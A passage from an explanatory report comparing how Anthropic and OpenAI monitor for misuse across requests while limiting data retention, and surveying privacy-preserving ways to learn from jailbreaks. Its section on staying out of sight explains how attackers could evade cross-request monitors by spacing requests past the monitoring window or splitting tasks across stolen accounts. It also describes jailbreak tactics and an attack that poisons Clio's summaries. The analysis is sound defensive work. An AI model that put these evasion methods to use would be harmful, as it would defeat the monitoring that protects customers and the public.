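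Under the June policy, Anthropic's staff could open a stored conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers used tools that prevented copying, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access.

A later version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, has looser wording. It gives content flagged for "potential harm" as an example of what reviewers may open, without the word "serious." The June version let Anthropic keep data beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation or the law required it, while the later version lets Anthropic do so on the basis of an automated flag alone.

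Many customers in regulated industries objected because, if Anthropic stored their text, they would have to notify their own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules for auditing sensitive data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026), by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

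In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it. But it called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests. The following week, on August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

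Bloomberg reported a day later that Anthropic would soften its rule. On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), developed with more than 100 customers. The system was in public beta by November 24 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

Anthropic no longer requires that it or a cloud company hold the data, but EFS customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, as The Stack noted. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore slightly overstates the change.

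Anthropic dropped the requirement for eligible businesses until EFS was ready. They could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR, so Anthropic went without the monitoring it had called essential. It may have considered these customers unusually low-risk, but credentials can be stolen from reputable companies too.

### How each system handles the text

Suppose someone steals an access key from the insurance firm in the earlier examples and uses it to plan a break-in at another company. The thief asks about a software weakness on Monday, remote access on Wednesday and security tools on Friday. Each request gets past the classifier that checks it in real time.

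Under EFS, the prompts and responses go to the insurance firm's cloud account. The firm encrypts them with its own key and decides who can open them. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated software analyzes a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons.

If the software connects the thief's three requests, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The firm's security staff retrieve the report and compare it with their own logs, so they can see what the thief asked, but Anthropic's staff can't. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and keeps the data within its environment.

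OpenAI's version for ZDR customers is similar. The customer sets up and controls the storage, and OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related requests. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity, which they can use to decide whether to act against the account. If the customer thinks the alert is a mistake, it can share the relevant text to support an appeal.

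The signal to OpenAI matters when the customer is the attacker. A front company that receives an alert about its own activity will ignore it, but OpenAI could still suspend the account. In its EFS announcement, Anthropic says that flags go directly to the customer but doesn't say what information, if any, Anthropic receives.

OpenAI also has a version that stores text on its own infrastructure, called Private Retention with PSP (formerly Eyes Off). In its August preview of OpenAI-hosted storage, OpenAI promised that customers would control the encryption keys and its staff would have no copies. Its current terms describe the logs as encrypted and rule out human review "unless required by applicable law." That exception suggests that OpenAI might be able to obtain readable text under a court order, although the terms don't explain how.

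| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Who controls the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Customer | Customer | Customer, according to the August preview |
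| Who investigates an alert | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, with OpenAI deciding on enforcement | Same as ZDR with PSP, according to the preview |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations | No prompts or responses | Category and severity | Category and severity, unless the law requires more |

OpenAI doesn't guarantee that a customer can stay on ZDR. Under its current terms, it can move specific customers to Private Retention for particular models if it notifies them in writing beforehand. It can instead impose Safety Retention, which lets its staff read whatever its classifiers flag, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its exception for suspected child sexual abuse images applies under every arrangement.

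Some features also need storage that these arrangements don't cover. Under EFS, Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them or they expire, and data from its code-execution tool can remain for up to 30 days. The API blocks some of the excluded features, such as new batch jobs, but Anthropic warns customers not to rely on it to block the rest. An engineer at the insurance firm could therefore send text that the arrangement doesn't cover by using the wrong feature. OpenAI likewise stores uploaded files and saved conversations even for customers with ZDR.

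It is less clear how Anthropic treats flagged chats under EFS. The two-year exception to ZDR for flagged chats appears under a heading that covers every arrangement, with no exemption for EFS. That is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's account that Anthropic keeps no copies after the transfer. Both could be true if Anthropic copied a flagged chat before sending the rest to the customer. But a business choosing EFS to avoid provider storage would want a clear answer in its contract.

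### Ways to stay out of sight

A patient attacker could wait until early requests fall outside the period the monitor examines. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of its rolling window, as Help Net Security noted, or explained why it chose to store data for 30 days. Anthropic expected someone developing a biological or chemical weapon to need help over weeks or months, so even a 30-day window might cover only part of the project.

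Accounts of EFS also differ on how long customers must keep the data. DeepLearning.AI described the 30-day requirement as unchanged, while The Stack reported that customers could apply their own retention policies. If a customer could delete everything after a week, an attacker could defeat the monitor by spacing requests eight days apart.

A monitor could also miss a split task because some of the pieces were never stored. OpenAI's Decisions API follows the same Private Retention policy as its main API for generating responses. The Decisions API terms mention keeping flagged content and "a sample of requests," but don't give the sample's size. If OpenAI kept 10% of requests, chosen independently, the chance of storing all three of the thief's unflagged questions would be one in 1,000, and the chance of storing at least two would be about 3%. OpenAI could do better by sampling whole accounts,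 which would store all the unflagged requests from 10% of attackers and none from the rest.

Attackers who use several companies' accounts are probably the hardest to catch. Suppose the thief has keys from the insurance firm, a law firm and a hospital, and asks one of the three questions through each. Each customer's storage would contain only one harmless-looking question, whereas a provider that held all the logs could search them together. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring across accounts, but neither announcement states whether the software can compare text from different customers. If it can't, customer-held storage protects privacy partly by preventing the provider from detecting this kind of attack.

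### Alerts without training examples

In the earlier comparison of two providers, the one with 30-day logs noticed the new attack and obtained an example on the same day, because the flagged conversation was the example. EFS separates noticing an attack from obtaining an example. The insurance firm has the text and can see exactly how the thief got an answer, but Anthropic's staff can't read the text. Pogorelec reports that the data isn't used to train models or classifiers.

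EFS can therefore help the firm cancel a stolen key, but it doesn't directly help Anthropic train its classifiers to block the same attack at another company. The firm could send Anthropic the attack, perhaps with names removed, but it gains little by doing so and may need its lawyers' approval. Otherwise, Anthropic has to find the attack through red-teaming, bounties or its consumer products.

OpenAI's rules probably have the same effect, although they are less explicit. OpenAI promises not to use API data to train or improve its models unless the customer opts in. A guard classifier is a model, so a literal reading covers it, but neither the August preview nor the current terms mentions classifiers. The design for ZDR customers also keeps the text from OpenAI's staff, who would need a customer to share an attack before they could study it. They could learn from a category and a severity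 rating that someone had attempted a serious cyberattack, but not whether the attacker had used role-play, translation or a stolen account with no jailbreak.

Safety Retention is different because OpenAI's staff can read flagged conversations. The training promise would still apply to the text, but a reviewer who saw a new tactic could describe it in a sentence, and red-teamers could then write their own examples of it. The terms don't address whether that would count as using customer data to improve a model.

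The same separation makes false alarms harder to fix. If the monitor keeps flagging an insurer's routine fraud investigations, the insurer can see why, but the provider sees at most a cluster of alerts from one customer. The provider would have to rely on the insurer to explain the mistake. Appeals can supply some of these explanations, but only from customers who think appealing is worth the effort.

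### Can customers check the promises?

The providers' best argument is that customers no longer have to rely entirely on a promise that employees won't read their conversations. Under EFS, the customer controls the storage and its access log. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that customers can create a key in their own cloud account, audit its use and remove Anthropic's access. A bank that noticed unexplained use of its key could investigate or cut off access, though cutting off access would presumably stop the monitoring too.

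Large customers have found this persuasive. Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, welcomed an arrangement in which the bank keeps its data while Anthropic runs the detection. But Wells Fargo helped design the system, and although its endorsement is evidence that EFS meets a bank's requirements, it isn't evidence that EFS catches attackers.

Critics doubt that customers can verify enough about how their text is used. DeepLearning.AI argued that keeping text from a company's employees does not keep it from the company's systems, because the monitoring software has to unlock the text to read it. A key log can show when the software unlocked the text, but not what it did with the text afterward. The objection is fair, though the provider's computers already have to process readable text to answer the request, and storing the text adds the possibility of reading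 it again later.

Soon after the announcements, when technical details were scarce, DeepLearning.AI also complained that neither company had disclosed its specific criteria for unsafe behavior or published an independent audit. OpenAI had promised a white paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to an appendix in a white paper.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible, because security products have long relied on signals derived from data instead of the data itself. In comments reported in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he said verification is the hard part. He added that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it stores some information, and that ZDR moves the work of investigating to the customer.

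That work could be substantial. If the software reviews a company's 5,000 accounts weekly with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the company would get about five false alerts a week, each of which might take hours to investigate. A large bank has staff for this, but a small insurer might start ignoring the alerts. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage and for moving data in and out.

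Customer-held logs also create a legal risk that ordinary ZDR avoids. The 2025 order to preserve OpenAI's logs didn't affect ZDR customers, but a company that uses EFS has a record that an opponent might request in a lawsuit against the company. According to DeepLearning.AI, neither provider has addressed whether a court could compel access to such logs in a lawsuit against the provider.

Neither company gives a detection rate, false-positive rate or typical time to an alert for monitoring across requests in its announcement or current data-retention terms. Anthropic has, however, published the success rates of attacks on its classifiers for single exchanges and the share of real traffic those classifiers refuse.

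The companies could test cross-request monitoring without reading any customer's text. They could give red-teamers accounts at invented companies and ask them to carry out tasks split across requests over days or weeks, sometimes using keys stolen from several of those invented companies. They could then measure how many attacks the monitor caught, how long detection took, and how much an attacker gained by waiting. Real customers who volunteer could report how many of their alerts were false.

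## Learning from users' attacks without storing their text

When a customer holds the logs, its staff can see how an attacker got past the model's safety rules, but the provider has no example to train on. The provider could try to solve this by briefly processing each conversation, keeping a less revealing record of it, and deleting the text.

| Method | What the provider keeps | What it loses | Test data |
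|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The text without names, numbers and similar details | Little of the attack | Documents containing personal details |
| Tactic description | A sentence about how the attack works | The exact wording | Jailbreaks from public chat logs |
| Grouped summaries | Descriptions of many similar conversations | Rare conversations | Mostly ordinary chats |
| Noisy fingerprint | A string of bits that similar prompts mostly share | Readable text | Jailbreaks posted online |
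| Private synthetic prompts | Invented prompts that resemble the real ones as a group | Rare prompts | Ordinary chats |
| Federated training | Changes to a classifier's parameters | All the text | 509 prompts, some of them attacks |

### Removing personal details

OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download to find and mask personal details. It covers eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The filter can run on a customer's own computers, so the insurance firm in the earlier examples could mask a conversation before sending it to the provider. Masking would leave most of the attack intact, so a classifier could still learn the thriller trick without knowing whose email account the employee wanted to open.

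On a standard benchmark, the filter found 98% of the personal details. At that rate, if its mistakes are independent, it has an 18% chance of missing at least one detail in a conversation that contains ten. The filter could do much worse on unfamiliar material. In one specialized field, its F1 score was only 54% until OpenAI trained it on a small amount of similar text, which raised the score to 96%. Jailbreaks often contain ciphers, misspellings or rare languages, and OpenAI warns that the filter's performance may vary across languages and scripts.

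Masking every listed detail still doesn't make a conversation anonymous. A message about a divorce at a twelve-person office may identify someone to a coworker without naming anyone. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) found at least a thousand pieces of sensitive text in about 12,000 prompts from a public chatbot dataset whose publishers had tried to remove conversations with personal information.

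Even if the provider deletes the redacted text after training, a membership inference attack can still use the classifier's scores to reveal whether it trained on a particular conversation. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on classifiers for several kinds of content, including multi-turn jailbreaks. On a classifier that detects distressed users, the attack identified 19% of the flagged training conversations at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 5% for random guessing.

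The examples that were hardest for a classifier leaked the most, which is a problem for active learning because it favors those examples. Hughes and colleagues found no sign that these examples differed from others in content, so a provider can't easily filter them out. Adding a little random noise to the scores made the attack somewhat less effective and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

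Training on paraphrases reduced the leak and improved accuracy, while training on exact copies made the leak worse. This is encouraging for defenses that train on many variants of an attack, but the researchers designed the paraphrasing test around a shortage of health conversations rather than around jailbreaks.

### Keeping only the tactic

A provider could keep a one-sentence description of each attack, such as "asks for the steps as dialogue in a thriller," and have red-teamers or a language model write new examples from it. WildTeaming did much the same with tactics from public logs. For security reasons, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly advises telling developers in general terms how a defense failed while keeping the exact prompts protected.

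A description works well for role-play attacks but badly for attacks that depend on exact characters. For example, no one could reproduce an algorithm-generated suffix from the description "adds a string of odd symbols."

The model that writes the description can also copy private details into it. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) asked several models to summarize 100 invented medical chats without including personal information. Claude Haiku 3's summaries still revealed the patient's disease in 49% of cases and age in 22%. A description of a jailbreak tactic is less likely to mention a disease, but it could easily include the name of the person whose account the attacker wanted to access. The provider could prevent this by making the model choose from a fixed list of tactics, but a new tactic wouldn't be on the list.

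### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain that a model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model describes each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, the final descriptions contained no private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

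Unlike a simple count of flags, these groups can show which subjects a guard classifier gets wrong. Anthropic found that its classifiers were wrongly flagging résumé advice, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Anthropic uses Clio with fewer privacy protections to find attackers. It turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorized staff trace results to accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts using the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play, and Anthropic removed the accounts after an investigation.

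Clio's safety searches exclude some customers, including trusted organizations with zero data retention. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

The protections in the ordinary version of Clio can fail if an attacker adds conversations to the data, because a minimum group size protects someone only if the other members of the group are genuine. Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their own copy of Clio, without the final privacy check, using invented medical chats mixed with 1,000 real ones. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker extracted a disease in 17% of cases, and it was always the correct one. With the most vulnerable models, the share was 65%. In a test with 100,000 chats, the share was 2% on Claude models, even though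 the attacker knew five symptoms.

Anthropic opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers in an August 2026 pilot. The company reported that independent auditors couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't adequately consider outsiders who add conversations to influence the summaries.

### What differential privacy guarantees

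Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a system outputs. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every pair of datasets that differ by one record,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

The symbols mean the following:

- **D and D′** are the two datasets. One contains a record that the other lacks, and they are otherwise identical. A record might be one conversation or everything one user wrote.
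- **M** is the procedure that turns a dataset into an output, such as a list of common attacks. It includes some randomness.
- **S** is any set of possible outputs, such as all lists that mention a particular attack.
- **P** is the probability, given the randomness in M, that the output belongs to S.
- **ε** (epsilon) is the privacy budget. A smaller number gives stronger protection. The number e is about 2.718.
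- **δ** (delta) is a small extra probability that loosens the limit. Researchers usually set it well below one divided by the number of records.

Suppose a provider uses such a procedure to list new attacks, with ε = 1, δ = 0 and one record per user. Suppose also that without the insurance employee's conversation, the list has a 0.01% chance of including the thriller trick. With the conversation, the chance is at most 0.01% × 2.718, or about 0.027%, so the list will almost certainly omit the trick when it first appears. Better engineering can't raise this limit, because it applies to every procedure with this guarantee.

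The limit loosens as more users send the same attack. Adding one user can multiply the probability by up to e, so adding ten can multiply it by up to e^10, or about 22,000.

| Users who send the attack | Highest possible chance that the list includes it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.027% |
| 3 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 11% |
| 10 | 100% |

With ten users, the formula no longer prevents the provider from learning about the attack, but the added noise may still keep the procedure from detecting the pattern.

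Differential privacy therefore preserves common patterns and suppresses unique ones, including a new jailbreak when it first appears. The guarantee protects a new exploit as strongly as a cancer diagnosis because it applies to every record regardless of content. A provider could exempt flagged conversations, but this would remove protection from users, such as nurses and novelists, whom the classifier flags by mistake.

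The same guarantee has little effect on accuracy when a provider counts something common. Suppose 10,000 of the day's requests score above a classifier's blocking threshold. With ε = 1 for each request, the provider could publish a count that is typically off by one or two.

Differential privacy also limits only what the output reveals. A provider can still store the original conversations, and would have to delete them to keep them from being exposed by a breach or court order.

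### How much the noise costs in practice

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a differentially private counterpart to Clio. It groups similar conversations, adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small. For each sampled conversation, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania then adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes a summary from the most common keywords without seeing the conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google has since used Urania to study requests for AI-generated images.

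The researchers tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of a million conversations. With the weakest privacy setting, its summaries covered 72.3% of the topics that a non-private method found. With the strongest, they covered 7.8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Another model usually preferred the private summaries to the non-private ones, but it rated both below 1.4 out of 5 on average.

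Even the strongest setting gave fairly weak privacy by the standards of the worked example. Each stage of the method uses some of the privacy budget, for a total ε of 5 at the strongest setting and 17 at the weakest. Liu and colleagues' guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each user, so someone who discusses an illness in ten conversations gets much less protection than someone who mentions it once.

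Urania would probably miss a new jailbreak tactic even if a few people had used it, because the group might be too small or the keyword list might have no word for the tactic. *SHIP*, a newer system for private analysis, faces the same basic constraint. *SHIP* (2026) notes that earlier methods mostly release only the categories that survive a noisy selection.

Yu and colleagues produced whole prompts instead of summaries. They trained a language model on 180,000 real prompts from the same log, limiting how much each prompt could affect the model and adding noise. The model then wrote a million synthetic prompts, which they sorted into 1,000 groups. They counted how many real prompts were closest to each group, added noise to the counts, and selected synthetic prompts in roughly those proportions.

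A chatbot trained on the selected synthetic prompts, with a total ε of about 6, gave better answers than a baseline model 67.8% of the time. With real prompts and no privacy protection, the figure was 68.9%. Much of this success came from the selection step, since the figure without it was 62.7%. These results are strong evidence that synthetic prompts can replace real ones for teaching a chatbot to follow ordinary instructions. Human labelers can then work on synthetic prompts instead of reading users' messages.

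Jailbreaks are harder to detect this way because they are rare. In that experiment, an average group contained 180 real prompts and the noise was typically about 10, so the count was accurate enough to use. A tactic that only three people had tried would be indistinguishable from the noise. If ten people a day used it, the count would take about three days to reach 30, or three times the typical noise. Even then, the method would detect the tactic only if the model had written prompts that used it, because the researchers formed the groups from synthetic prompts.

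Later papers try other ways to generate private text. *DP-RFT* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, and *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) starts from numerical representations of text. Better methods may waste less of the privacy budget, but they can't exceed the limit in the formula.

### Fingerprints of attacks

*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) tests a different approach on actual jailbreaks. The Microsoft researchers designed their system to let the company's separate AI services warn each other about attacks without sharing customers' prompts. It masks personal details, converts the prompt to a list of numbers, keeps only whether each number is positive, and randomly flips some of the resulting bits to produce a fingerprint. Similar prompts have mostly matching bits, so another service can compare the fingerprint with those of prompts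 it has received.

The researchers mixed jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected online, along with versions reworded by GPT-4o, with real WildChat prompts, for a total of 100,000. With about 12% of the bits flipped, the closest fingerprint was the correct match 79.2% of the time. The rate was 85.3% when they compared the full lists of numbers without privacy protection.

A provider that deletes all text could use fingerprints to search for earlier uses of a newly reported attack. Gill and colleagues estimate that 30 days of fingerprints would take up 111 gigabytes for a service that receives 10 million prompts a day. If a bounty hunter reported the thriller trick on day 12, the provider could look for similar prompts from day 0 onward. It would need to keep an account identifier with each fingerprint to know who had sent those prompts.

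However, false matches would be an even bigger problem than in a search of stored text. In a test with reworded attacks, the system wrongly matched roughly 8% of unrelated pairs of prompts. At that rate, a search of 300 million fingerprints would return about 25 million false matches.

The privacy protection is also weaker than it sounds. The 12% flip rate corresponds to an ε of 2 for each bit. This adds up across the 768 bits of the researchers' shorter fingerprints, so the ε for a whole prompt can be up to 1,536, which is no meaningful limit. When the researchers strengthened the protection to an ε of 1 per bit, the correct match came first only 44% of the time in a collection of 50,000, and at 0.1 per bit it never came first. A fingerprint may still be hard to turn back into readable text, but the researchers didn't test that.

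### Training where the text already is

In federated training, the text stays on users' devices or customers' servers. The provider sends each participant a copy of its classifier, which the participant trains on its own examples. The provider then collects the parameter changes, averages them, and sends out the updated classifier for another round.

This would suit businesses that already store their own logs under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The insurance firm could train the classifier on the attack it found, and the provider could use the result to protect other companies. But this approach would need a new agreement with customers, since Anthropic doesn't currently use that data to train classifiers.

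Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, tried the method on 509 harmless and malicious prompts, divided among three simulated participants. After ten rounds, the classifier correctly labeled all 102 test prompts, as did a classifier trained on all the data in one place. The test was evidently too easy to reveal a difference. It was also too small to measure false alarms well, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts would still have about a 7% chance of labeling all 51 harmless test prompts correctly.

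Averaging can also dilute a new attack, which is a bigger problem. If 100 companies take part equally and only the insurance firm has seen the thriller trick, its changes make up one hundredth of the average. The provider could give unusual changes more weight, but that would make it easier for a malicious participant to corrupt the classifier. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) warns of such corruption and notes that the changes themselves can expose participants' data. Differential privacy would reduce the exposure but further weaken the insurance firm's contribution.

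The firm also has to notice the attack first. If it misses a successful attack and trains on the message as a harmless example, it will reinforce the classifier's mistake.

### Asking users to share

A single example can be enough to train a defense against a new attack, so a provider might do better to ask users for the text than to extract a weak signal from everyone's data. When a classifier flags a conversation, the provider could show the user exactly what it wants to keep, say for how long, and ask permission. It could mask names first, because the user can't consent for other people mentioned in the conversation.

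The obvious objection to asking users to share flagged conversations is that attackers will refuse. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 flagged conversations were attacks. If 10% of the innocent users and 1% of the attackers agree to share, the provider gets 80 harmless conversations and two attacks. Those 80 could be very useful for reducing false alarms, but the provider would learn little about the other 198 attacks from two that people were willing to share. Attackers would also learn from the request that they had been flagged, and some might agree in order to plant misleading examples.

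The objection is weaker when the attacker isn't the person who controls the text. If a thief uses the insurance firm's stolen access key, the firm can share the thief's prompts and has a reason to want the attack blocked. An employer may also be willing to share an employee's attempt to break into a colleague's email. A provider could make this easier by agreeing with customers in advance on what they will share after an incident, with a short deadline and a limit on how the provider can use it.

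Some attackers may also agree to share their conversations, like the hobbyists who already post their jailbreaks. But a criminal with a private exploit has no reason to agree, and if the classifier never flags the conversation, the provider won't know to ask.
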